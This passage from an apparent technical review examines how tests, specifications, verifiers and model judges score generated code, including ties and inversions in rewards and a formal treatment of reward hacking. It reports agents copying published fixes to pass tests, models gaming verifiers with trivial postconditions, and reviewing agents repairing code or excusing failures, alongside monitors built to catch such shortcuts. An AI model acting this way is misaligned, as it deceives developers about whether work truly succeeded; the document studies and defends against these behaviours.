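The same idea works when a task asks for data instead of a program. Rajan took the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in known ways, such as scaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows, then ran the tasks' graders on the 780 damaged versions. For 35 tasks, the grader accepted no clearly wrong output. One of the other five graders checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table whose other entries had become "not a number".

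### Comparing programs that pass

In differential testing, the tester runs two or more passing programs on the same new inputs and looks for an input where their outputs differ. This doesn't require a reference solution. Some inputs reveal more differences than others, as with the four last-digit programs.

| Input | A | B | C | D | Different outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
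| −25 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| −123 | 7 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 4 |

All four programs return different outputs for the input −123. At most one of those outputs can be right, so the person who set the task can choose among the programs by giving the correct output for that input. An answer for 47 would not distinguish between three of the programs.

The comparison shows that the programs disagree, but not which one is right. Taking a vote is no more reliable here than it is for choosing among samples. The most common answer for −25 is 5, which is correct, but if a model had written three variants of program A and one of program B, the most common answer for −123 would be 7, which is wrong.

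### Training one model to break another's programs

In adversarial generation, one model writes programs and another writes tests to expose their faults. A useful test must have the right expected output, and the faulty program must fail it. A test writer rewarded only for making programs fail could earn that reward by writing tests with wrong expected outputs, which correct programs would fail too.

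One way to avoid wrong expected outputs in tests is to have the model write only the inputs. HardTests, which He and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a model write a program that generates inputs for contest problems. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues add a second program that checks each input against the limits in the problem statement, such as a list length between 1 and 50. The reference solution then supplies the expected outputs. With the best model they tried, the method produced test suites for 95% of the problems, and the suites caught 93% of a collection of wrong solutions (the abstract gives 95%). Those solutions were written by models imitating programmers of different skill, so the suites could catch a smaller share of the mistakes a model makes in training. Ye and colleagues report that training on the new tests raised scores by 3% to 5% across three benchmarks.

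Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, begin with faulty programs that pass some of the existing tests and fail others. They show these programs to a model and ask it for tests that at least one of them would fail. After checking the tests against the reference, they group those that catch the same programs and keep a few from each group, so that the suite covers many kinds of mistake. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.4% on LiveCodeBench when trained with their method, 65.3% with their re-implementation of HardTests, and 65.8% with tests that a model wrote directly. HardTests did no better than the simplest approach in this comparison, though its own developers might have got better results from it.

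Other researchers train the test writer itself. Xu and colleagues use one model to write both programs and tests, and they train its test writing in two stages. In the first stage, a test earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution passes it. This reward alone would encourage trivial tests, so in the second stage one of the model's own recent wrong programs must also fail the test. Starting with the second stage doesn't work well because a small model's tests almost never meet both conditions, so the model gets almost no reward to learn from.

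Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 5.6% of the time with a single program and 5.8% of the time when its own tests were used to choose among 16 programs for the same problem, so the tests barely helped. After training, it was right 12.3% of the time with a single program and 20.5% with the tests.

Xu and colleagues also worked out when this kind of selection can be trusted. Let α be the chance that a generated test contradicts the reference solution. Let δ be the chance that a test agrees with the reference and breaks a given wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to break. If at least one of *N* programs is right and the developer picks the one that passes the most of *K* independent tests, the chance of picking a wrong one is at most

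(N − 1) exp(−K(δ − α)²/2).

With 16 programs, it takes 127 tests to bring this limit below 5% if δ exceeds α by 0.3, and 1,141 tests if δ exceeds α by 0.1. The guarantee requires δ to be larger than α. A single wrong program can break that condition, as program A does if the test writer tries only positive numbers.

*CURE*, the method in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, needs a set of trusted tests but no reference solution. It counts a program as right if it passes all the trusted tests. Suppose three of eight programs are right by this standard and five are wrong. A new test earns 4 if all three right programs pass it and four of the five wrong ones fail it. It earns 0 if every program passes it or every program fails it. It earns −2 if one of the right programs fails it and two of the wrong ones pass it.

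This reward handles both kinds of bad test, but it relies on the trusted tests, which can miss errors. If one of the three "right" programs is a false positive, a new test that exposes it is treated as failing a right program and can't earn more than zero. Wang and colleagues report gains of 5.3% in the accuracy of single programs and 9.0% when generated tests are used to choose among several, so the method helps a model write better code within the limits of the tests it starts from.

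*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a test writer on faulty programs that become harder to break as it improves. Whenever the test writer can break a program, the method samples others until one passes its latest test but fails a suite written by people. The test writer has to predict the expected output itself. After training, 74% of its tests had the right output, and 37% both had the right output and exposed the bug, compared with 16% for an earlier trained test writer of the same size.

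So about a quarter of its tests were wrong. If the errors were independent and the reward required a program to pass all of ten such tests, a correct program would earn it only about 5% of the time. Choosing the program with the highest pass rate, as they did when selecting among samples, is much less sensitive to wrong tests.

The same experiments suggest a trade-off between finding inputs that expose a bug and working out the correct outputs for them. When the reward included a separate bonus for inputs that could expose the bug, 63% of inputs could do so, but only 45% of the expected outputs were right. When the reward counted only tests with both a bug-exposing input and a correct output, 48% of inputs could expose the bug and 68% of the expected outputs were right. Either way, 30% of tests were usable. Inputs that expose subtle bugs are often unusual cases, for which the right output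 is harder to work out.

### Someone has to choose the answer

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one whose tests pass every solution that satisfies the instructions and fail every other solution. Tests that are too weak pass some incorrect solutions, and tests that are too strict fail some correct ones. All the methods above help tests reject incorrect solutions. To make sure that tests accept correct solutions, most of these methods check only that the reference solution passes, so a "correct" expected output is simply whatever the reference outputs.

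That does no harm for −123 in the last-digit task, because the description determines the answer and the reference gets it right. The factorial task's description does not determine the answer for −1, and differential testing would flag this input immediately, because the three common programs handle it differently. The table shows which of them would pass a new test of `factorial(-1)`, depending on the result the test's author chose to expect.

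| Expected result for −1 | Loop | Recursive function | `math.factorial` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| An error about the value | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Any error | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The number 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

If the reference solution calls `math.factorial`, an automatic method will add the second row's test. If the reference is a loop, it will add the last row's test, and a program that rejects negative numbers will fail. Either way, earning the reward now depends on guessing how the author happened to write the reference. If negative numbers are outside the precondition, all three programs are acceptable, but the test fails two of them.

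This problem also arises in science. One of the graders in Rajan's output experiment accepted a map of magnetic susceptibility after every value had been increased by 34%. Making the grader stricter is easy, but the method used to make such maps naturally underestimates the values, so someone who knows the field has to decide how much error is acceptable.

The earlier example, in which 10% of the model's programs are right and 30% are wrong but pass the tests, shows the harm from an arbitrary test. Here are four changes to the suite.

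| Change to the suite | Right and passing | Wrong and passing | Share of passing programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Rejects nine tenths of the wrong programs | 10% | 3% | 77% |
| Does the same, but also rejects half the right ones | 5% | 3% | 63% |
| Settles an open point arbitrarily, rejecting half of each | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The third row is still a large improvement for a developer who only wants to pick one good program, since they can draw more samples to replace the rejected ones. It is less useful in training, where half the right programs count as failures and become less likely. The last row helps in neither case, because it halves the number of passing programs without making a passing program more likely to be right.

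Partial credit can soften the effect in training, but only up to a point. Zhang, Yan and colleagues designed their reward partly to protect correct programs from faulty tests. A program that passes every test earns 1.1, one that passes none earns −0.1, and any other earns a tenth of its pass rate. Suppose one of 200 tests is arbitrary, four programs in a group of eight fail only that test, and the other four pass half the suite. The better four earn about 0.10 and the rest 0.05, so GRPO gives each of the better four an advantage of +1. But if one of them happens to match the reference solution on the arbitrary test, it earns 1.1 and is the only program with a positive advantage. The other three, which are just as good, each get an advantage of −0.29.

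### How often tests demand too much

Benchmarks made from real software changes are especially prone to this error. Their tests come from the project's own fix, so they may check names, messages or formats that the original programmer chose but the problem report doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, at least 59.4% of which had tests that reject correct solutions. This percentage can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail tasks with unfair tests. Still, it amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the tasks that OpenAI did not audit.

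SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, had similar faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks as flawed, while engineers judged 34.1% to be flawed. In one task, a hidden test required two spaces where the task's text specified one, so a program that followed the text exactly would fail.

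Dan and colleagues then reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. They repaired 391 and removed 89. The table lists each of these 480 tasks once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
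| The grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 is easy to misread because more than half of it comes from the grading software and environment, and many of those repairs only limited a test run to the relevant files. Unstated requirements and contradictions account for 156 tasks, or 21% of the original set. In one of these tasks, two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample" because the reference solution removed ".app".

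Weak tests are harder to notice than over-strict ones, because people investigate when a good solution fails but have little reason to when a bad one passes. The count of tasks classified mainly as having insufficient tests, only 34, may therefore understate the problem. Rajan's search of the repaired benchmark, described earlier, showed that many weak tests remained. The engineers had also chosen not to write new tests. For instance, they discarded a task whose tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

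In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq and colleagues measured both errors on the same programs. An author who hadn't written the tasks audited the descriptions, reference solutions and tests. Of the 138 tasks with detailed records, 28 had tests that required behaviour missing from the description, and the auditor showed that 59 had tests a wrong solution could pass. After repairing the tasks, the team regraded 1,890 stored programs. The grade changed for 170 (9.0%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

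The audit raised the overall pass rate only from 91.0% to 91.2%, because the two errors nearly cancelled. But it doubled the gap between the best and worst models, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points, an effect that the overall pass rate doesn't show.

Tests added to catch wrong programs can also demand more than the task description specifies. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, collected 110 programs that passed the visible tests of HumanEval and MBPP tasks but failed the larger EvalPlus suites. Two models judged that for 68 of these programs, the description didn't settle the value that the hidden tests expected. The exact share deserves little weight, because one of the models was the agent that had run the study and Dong made this comparison after seeing the results. Still, the finding fits with Zhang's audit of suspect MBPP programs.

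### Trying a new test on good programs first

The easiest safeguard is to run each new test on the reference solution before using it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block wrong patches for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed. Most of these failures were probably plain errors in the tests rather than subtle disputes about the task description. In a check of six failing tests from an earlier run, one asserted that a function for encoding special characters should decode them, and another gave a function the same argument twice.

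Adding such a test to an all-or-nothing reward would turn the task into one like those in ImpossibleBench.

Asking a model whether a test works is less reliable than running the test. In the run without the reference check, a model judge concluded that the new tests had repaired seven of the eight tasks that really accepted wrong patches, but running the tests confirmed only one. After Rajan discarded tests that failed on the reference, in all the judge's remaining errors that could be checked, both the reference and the wrong patch passed the test, so the test did no harm but failed to block the wrong patch. A new test therefore needs two runs, one on the reference, which should pass, and one on the wrong program, which should fail. Using both runs, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data.

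These runs still can't reveal a test that copies an accidental choice from the reference, because the reference always passes such a test. Finding one requires a program written by someone who hasn't seen the reference. To repair a task, Dan and colleagues had engineers add missing requirements to the description, then give the new text to another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the edit only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests.

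One such program is a small sample. If a test rejects 20% of acceptable programs, a single independent program has an 80% chance of passing and leaving the fault unnoticed. With ten programs, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 11%. The chance is higher when the programmers share habits, since they tend to make the same unstated choices.

Contest sites have many accepted human solutions. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, used them to extend the tests for a large collection of contest problems. They first reran the solutions on the original tests to confirm which were correct. A model then wrote ten input generators per problem, and each generator produced 15 candidate tests. The researchers kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on its output. Running these extra programs takes little compute. The new tests also showed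 that some accepted solutions were wrong.

Failures were harder to interpret because, as Chambon and colleagues point out, when a supposedly correct solution fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the solution may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable for this kind of testing. They therefore filtered heavily, keeping 2,723 of 12,275 problems. They removed some for unrelated reasons, such as tests that ran too long, but they also accepted losing usable problems to get more reliable labels.

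The two small tasks show how an agreement rule can fail. Suppose the pool for the last-digit task contains B and two other correct programs, one of which reads the last character of the number's text. All three return 3 for −123, so the developer keeps the test, which removes A, C and D with almost no effort. Now suppose the pool contains A, B and C, all of which passed the original tests. They return three different values for −123, so the rule discards the test, even though it would have removed A and C. The three factorial programs also disagree about −1, but there the rule is right to discard the test. The developer has to read the task description to distinguish the two cases, because the programs disagree in both.

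## Other ways to say what is wanted: properties, proofs, reviewers and questions

An example test gives the right answer for one input, so someone has to work out an answer for every input they want to check. A developer could instead write a rule that all the answers must follow, prove that a program follows it, have a person or a model judge the code, or ask the person who set the task what they want. Each approach distinguishes some programs that example tests score the same, but fails to distinguish others.

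### Rules for every output

A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, list its three parts as the property, a generator of valid inputs, and an oracle. Koen Claessen and John Hughes published QuickCheck, an early tool for such tests, in 2000.

A lookup table such as program D is very unlikely to pass this kind of test, because its writer couldn't know which inputs the generator would produce. The tester doesn't need to know the exact output either. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) gives the example of checking that no database command built from user input contains unescaped special characters.

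It is hard to write a rule that excludes every wrong answer. If a test of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes on every input. GenProg's search produced a program that exploited this gap. The table shows five possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3] and the rules each one follows.

| Output | In order | Same length as the input | Same set of values | Rearrangement of the input |
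|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Yes | No | No | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| [1, 1, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tester who noticed the empty list might add the rules about length and values, but those still allow [1, 1, 3], which is wrong. Requiring the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input excludes everything except [1, 3, 3]. Those two rules allow exactly one output for any list of whole numbers.

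These two rules still give the same reward to programs that differ in other ways. They don't require a stable sort, which keeps items with equal sorting keys, such as people of the same age, in their original order. They also don't limit running time, so a program could pass by trying every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. Eight items have at most 40,320 arrangements, which take almost no time to try, so a generator that produced only short lists would never reveal the problem. Twenty items have up to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take 77 years to try at a billion a second.

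A metamorphic relation is a rule that compares a program's outputs on related inputs. For the last-digit task, a number and its negative must give the same result, so f(−n) = f(n). Programs A, C and D all break this rule at 123, and the tester can discover that without knowing the correct output for either input. But a wrong program can still follow the rule, as a function that always returns 0 does.

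A second relation requires that adding 10 to any n ≥ 0 leave the result unchanged. If both relations hold for every integer, the results for 0 to 9 determine all the others. The three original tests fix the results for numbers ending in 3, 5 and 0. The other seven final digits remain open, so there are 10⁷ possible functions (again allowing only the digits 0 to 9 as outputs). Seven more examples, one for each remaining digit, would reduce these to one. Without the relations, the three tests left 10²⁵³ possible functions even for single-byte inputs.

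Relations can also be wrong. If the tester forgot the condition n ≥ 0, program A would pass the second relation and the correct program B would fail it, because B returns 3 for −3 and 7 for 7.

The tester also checks the relations on only a sample of inputs, so the earlier points about random testing still apply. A useful sample can be hard to produce when the precondition is demanding. For example, a random list is almost never a strictly increasing list of positive numbers. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, generated inputs for 3,910 small programs. When they ignored the precondition while generating inputs, a median of 11.8% of the inputs satisfied it. When they built the common kinds of condition into the generator, the median rose to 100%, and they obtained valid inputs for 346 programs that previously had none.

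Language models can now write all three parts of a property-based test. Naziri and colleagues tried two such systems on ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136. The confirmed reports show that the properties find real faults, but not how many they miss.

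### Proofs about every input

Formal verification replaces a sample of test inputs with a proof. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a specification consisting of a precondition, which defines the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which the result must meet. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the program finishes and meets the postcondition on every permitted input.

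The proof covers −123 along with every other integer, but it shows only that the program meets the specification, which can be wrong. Suppose the specification for the last-digit task asks for a result r from 0 to 9 such that n − r is a multiple of 10. Program A meets it for every integer. For −123 it returns 7, and −123 − 7 = −130. Program B returns the correct digit, 3, but −123 − 3 = −126, which isn't a multiple of 10. A sound verifier would therefore accept the wrong program and reject the right one.

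Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how well models write programs together with proofs. They gave nine models formal specifications in three languages, with up to five attempts per task for most tasks. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The best single model for each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these figures probably understate what models can do now.

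Bursuc and colleagues then read a small random sample of the successes. In about 9%, the specification was too weak, and in another 15%, a language model had translated it badly from another language. The models had solved those tasks as written, sometimes with trivial programs, which was legitimate because the specifications allowed them.

A model can also get a verifier to accept a program without proving anything, for example by adding an instruction to assume the claim or by changing the postcondition to "true". Bursuc and colleagues blocked both tricks. For training, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) adds an audit of the submitted code that can override the verifier's result.

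#### How many outputs a specification allows

Silva and colleagues found a way to prove whether programs that produce different outputs can satisfy the same specification. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some permitted input.

To prove that a specification is weak, the tool looks for two programs that both pass verification but give different outputs on the same input. These are tied programs as described throughout this report, with verification in place of tests. The tool makes small changes to the original program, keeps the versions that still pass, and runs them on generated inputs. To prove that a specification is strong, it uses Dafny to show that any two outputs meeting the specification for the same input must be equal.

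One specification was for a program that calculates the fewest rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The benchmark labelled this specification "strong", but its postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 passes the same verification.

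Of the 3,910 specifications, 3,323 (85%) were weak. That rate is a poor guide to specifications in general, because most of these came from a benchmark whose makers had asked a language model to write a strong and a weak version for each problem. The share of specifications labelled strong that were actually weak is more informative. It was 70.2% (252 of 359) in that benchmark's single-program files, and the figures imply it was about 10% in a second benchmark, where people had assigned the labels.

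A weak specification is sometimes appropriate. If a task allows people of the same age to appear in any order, its specification should allow more than one output. A strong specification can also be wrong. The one in the last-digit example allows only the wrong answer, 7, for −123. Silva and colleagues found one specification in the human-labelled benchmark that allowed only a single behaviour, which didn't match the description.

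The same problem occurs in serious software. Silva and colleagues report that other researchers examined IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Its specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did. The researchers removed the code that discarded repeated requests, and the damaged system still passed verification.

#### Checking a specification against a description

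Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked models to write specifications for 581 contest problems from their ordinary descriptions. They turned each specification into a program and tested whether it accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the difficult test cases came from contestants who had tried to break one another's solutions.

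The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every check for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8%. It would have scored 76.6% if Agarwal and colleagues had checked only whether its specifications accepted what they should, so many of them were too permissive. The model often understood a problem well enough to program it even when its specification was faulty. Of 187 such problems where each input had one correct output, it solved 153 in Python.

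Like tests of programs, these checks cover only a finite set of cases. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) acknowledges that a specification can pass all its tests and still be wrong on other cases. *VeriContest* (2026) combines three kinds of evidence: a proof that a program accepted by the contest site meets each specification, checks of the specification against wrong outputs, and a review of every problem by at least two experts.

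Asking a model whether a specification matches its description takes less work but is less reliable. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be faulty. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) suggest in *claimcheck* that a judge that has just read "sort a list" is likely to read the specification as one for sorting. They therefore have one model translate the specification into English without seeing the description, and a second model compare the two texts. In one case, the description asked for a program to remove the first item of a list, and the translation showed that the specification called for removing the last.

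Their Dafny test set contained 182 mismatched pairs, all of which passed verification by design. The score averaged how often the judge accepted good pairs and how often it caught bad ones. It rose from 84.0% with a single question to 93.1% with the two steps. About half of that gain came from better instructions, since adding the same hints to the single question raised the score to 88.9%. When the judge also saw the specification, the extra step made almost no difference for the strongest judge they tried.

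The problem is especially clear when developers train models to write specifications. *Re:Form* (2025) includes a reward for specifications that the given program provably meets. The postcondition "true" earns that reward for any program that finishes. *SpecRL* (2026) gives such specifications a reward of zero, because a model might otherwise learn to prefer them to meaningful attempts that fail verification. This rules out "true", but "the answer isn't negative" is almost as empty and needs a different check.

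### Reviewers, and rewards that wear out

A reviewer can reject code for reasons nobody wrote down as a test or rule. Reviewers also disagree. METR found that maintainers approved only 68% of patches their own projects had already accepted. Human review is far too slow to score every program in a training run, so developers mostly use models as reviewers.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team (2026) reports on its experience with rewards at Alibaba and judges them by three criteria. A reward is scalable if producing it takes few enough resources for training, faithful to the extent that it captures the user's intention, and robust if it stays accurate on unusual inputs and when a model is learning to score well on it. In the team's view, most methods meet two of the three. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of the intention; model judges are scalable and faithful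 but easy to exploit; expert review is faithful and robust but doesn't scale. The team's own results suggest that tests are less robust than this.

#### Judging the tasks and watching the work

They first had an agent review the tasks themselves. The agent read each task's instructions, explored the software, ran commands and decided whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Some instructions referred to private discussions that no model could read, and some tests required a spelling mistake from the original program.

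The team compared the agent's verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of actual positives it found). The agent's F1 score for judging whether tests matched instructions was 75.0% at first, 78.7% with worked examples and 81.2% when it could also see the reference solution. Its precision in that last setup was 75.9%, so about a quarter of its positive verdicts disagreed with the human labels.

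Removing the tasks that the agent rejected improved training results on two public software benchmarks and made little difference on a third, although the team shows this only as curves. The team also found that tasks no attempt had solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a developer who assumes that unsolved tasks are merely hard would keep training on them.

They next examined how agents got their patches to pass. Agents looked for the published solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The team built a monitor that checks the record of each attempt for suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix, and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews recent attempts and adds new patterns.

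The table gives the averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row adds the first two.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model has the lower overall pass rate, so anyone choosing by test results alone would pick the other one. But the monitor that shaped the training also counted the shortcuts, so if the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't detect, those passes would appear in the first row. A flagged patch may also be correct, since a copied fix still fixes the bug, so the figures measure how the agents worked rather than how often tests accept wrong programs.

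#### Judges of pages, projects and conversations

For web pages, the team tried a static judge, which reads the code and looks at screenshots. It ranked eight models in much the same order as people did. But a reward depends on individual judgements, and the judge agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Models trained with static judges also learned to write longer and longer code, because length raised the score. A judge that watched the finished page being clicked through in a browser didn't have this problem, and selecting training examples with it raised a model's score in the team's human evaluation from 78 to 84.

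For whole software projects, they had a reviewing agent inspect the result and write its own tests. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some repaired the program before grading it or made excuses for failed tests. Better instructions helped, but even more detailed instructions made the agent worse. The final version picked the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, where "best" meant the highest score on the project's original test suite. The team was therefore measuring the reviewer against the kind of proxy it was meant to improve on. Training on examples selected by the reviewer's score gave a result of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same amount of randomly selected data. Training on all the data, about twice as much, gave 24.8.

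Finally, they learned from users. A model labelled 535,737 exchanges between Alibaba's engineers and a coding assistant by the engineer's reaction. After the initial requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Training the coding model away from work that had drawn negative reactions raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%.

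The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. In the run without the monitor, honest passes fell sharply late in training while the overall pass rate stayed high. But the team compared an updated monitor with no monitor. To show that the updates mattered, they would need a third run with a monitor that never changed. The conclusion also depends on the reward having gaps. An exact check of decimal arithmetic has none, so it stays effective as models improve.

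Most of this evidence comes from the company's internal experiments, which used unreleased model versions, conversations from its own staff, and several private benchmarks. Outsiders can't replicate them.

### Asking which behaviour is right

Alibaba's engineers reacted after the assistant had done the work, but a developer can also ask the person who set the task before choosing a program. Once differential testing has found an input on which the candidate programs disagree, such as −123 in the last-digit task, that person can choose among them by giving the right output.

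A concrete question also helps the person answering. The Qwen team observe that people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. For example, someone who never thought about negative numbers can still answer a question about −123 immediately.

In 2010, Susmit Jha, Sumit Gulwani and colleagues built a method called oracle-guided synthesis around such questions. It starts with a few examples and a fixed set of components, such as "take the absolute value" and "take the remainder after dividing by 10". A solver finds a program made from the components that fits the examples. It then looks for a second program that also fits but gives a different output on some input. The oracle, which can be a person or an existing program, supplies the right output for that input. The input and its right output become a new example, and the process repeats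 until no such second program exists.

The procedure resembles the one by Bergadano and Gunetti, except that it builds a program instead of testing one. Its guarantee also depends on which alternative programs the solver can build. With both components available, the solver can build A and B, and one question about a suitable negative number tells them apart. If it has only the remainder component, A is the only program it can build that fits the original three tests. It would find no rival, so the method would stop with the wrong program without asking a question, unless a separate check caught the mistake.

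With a language model, the candidates are programs sampled from it. In the earlier example, where 10% of samples are right and 30% are wrong but pass, choosing by tests alone gives a right program at most 25% of the time. If questions can separate every right program from every wrong one, the developer gets a right program whenever the samples include one, which happens 65% of the time with ten samples.

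The person's effort depends on how many questions they have to answer and how hard the questions are. A person who only approves or rejects a proposed answer can at best halve the possibilities each time, so separating eight equally likely behaviours takes three questions. Asking the person for the correct output can take one question, but they then have to work the output out, which is easy if the program returns a number's last digit but hard if it is a compiler. More questions also give the person more chances to make a mistake. If each answer is right 90% of the time, three answers are all right only 73% of the time.

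If the answer to a question settles a point that the description left open, such as what the factorial of −1 should return, the developer should add that answer to the description as well as to the tests.

In training, the developer can reuse each answer as a test for every later program, so the developer's work grows with the number of tasks rather than with the millions of programs a run may produce. But the developer is asked a question only when candidate programs disagree. If every program the model writes for the last-digit task is a version of A, they all return 7 for −123, and the developer is not asked about that input.

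## What tied rewards imply for specifying rewards

In the last-digit task, the tests gave the wrong program, `n % 10` (program A), the same score as the right one, `abs(n) % 10` (program B), which is a tie. A reward with ties nearly always contains inversions too, where the wrong behaviour earns more than the right one. Because of an inversion, raising the reward can take a model further from what its designer wants.

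### From ties to inversions

If a test suite accepts every correct program, each correct program earns a reward of 1, which is the maximum whether the reward is binary or a pass rate. An incorrect program can earn the same reward as a correct one or less, but never more.

A false negative removes this guarantee. If a suite for the factorial task expects −1 to give 1, then under the binary reward a program that calls `math.factorial` earns 0, while a lookup table of the suite's expected answers earns 1. An over-strict test can therefore give a plainly wrong program a higher reward than an acceptable one, which a missing test can't do.

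But training adjusts a policy rather than picking a single program. A policy's expected reward is the average over all the programs it may write, and this average can rank a worse policy above a better one even when the reward never puts two individual programs in the wrong order.

| Policy | Expected reward | Share of right programs |
|---|---|---|
| Writes B half the time and a failing program otherwise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
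| Always writes A | 1 | 0 |

Anyone comparing these two policies by reward would choose the one that is always wrong.

Almost any policy can be changed slightly so that its pass rate rises while its correctness falls. The earlier starting model writes right programs 10% of the time, wrong programs that pass 30% of the time, and failing programs 60% of the time. Moving one percentage point from the right programs and one from the failing programs to the wrong programs that pass changes these shares to 9%, 32% and 59%. The pass rate rises from 40% to 41%, while correctness falls from 10% to 9%. The same change is possible for any policy that sometimes writes a right program and sometimes a failing one.

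### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a general theory on comparisons like these. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

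Both inequalities are strict, so a tie in either reward doesn't count as hacking. If correctness is the true reward, a suite that accepts every correct program is unhackable as long as each policy writes a single fixed program. It becomes hackable once the policy set includes mixtures, which randomize between programs, as the table above shows.

By their main theorem, this happens to nearly every proxy. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning roughly some policy together with every small change to its probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies in the same order. A useful proxy therefore can't just tie some policies that the true reward ranks differently and agree with it on the rest.

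The proof is short for policies that may toss a coin at the start to choose a plan and then follow it throughout. Suppose two non-constant rewards are unhackable. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise can reach every value in between. Any other policy π matches the mixture with λ = α on the true reward and λ = β on the proxy. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π on one reward and lower on the other. This inversion contradicts unhackability, so α must equal β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

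The table is an example of this argument. Always writing B is best on both measures, and always writing a failing program is worst. Always writing A matches α = 0 on correctness and β = 1 on passing. The mixture halfway between these values writes B half the time.

When a policy makes a fresh random choice at each step, mixing probabilities no longer has this simple effect, and Skalse and colleagues needed a longer proof. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem with a different argument. At any policy, either some small change raises one value and lowers the other, or the two values rise and fall together. If they rise and fall together at every policy, they rank the policies identically. Moving one point from each of two groups to a third, as above, is the kind of change that produces an inversion.

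The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly the best possible proxy reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

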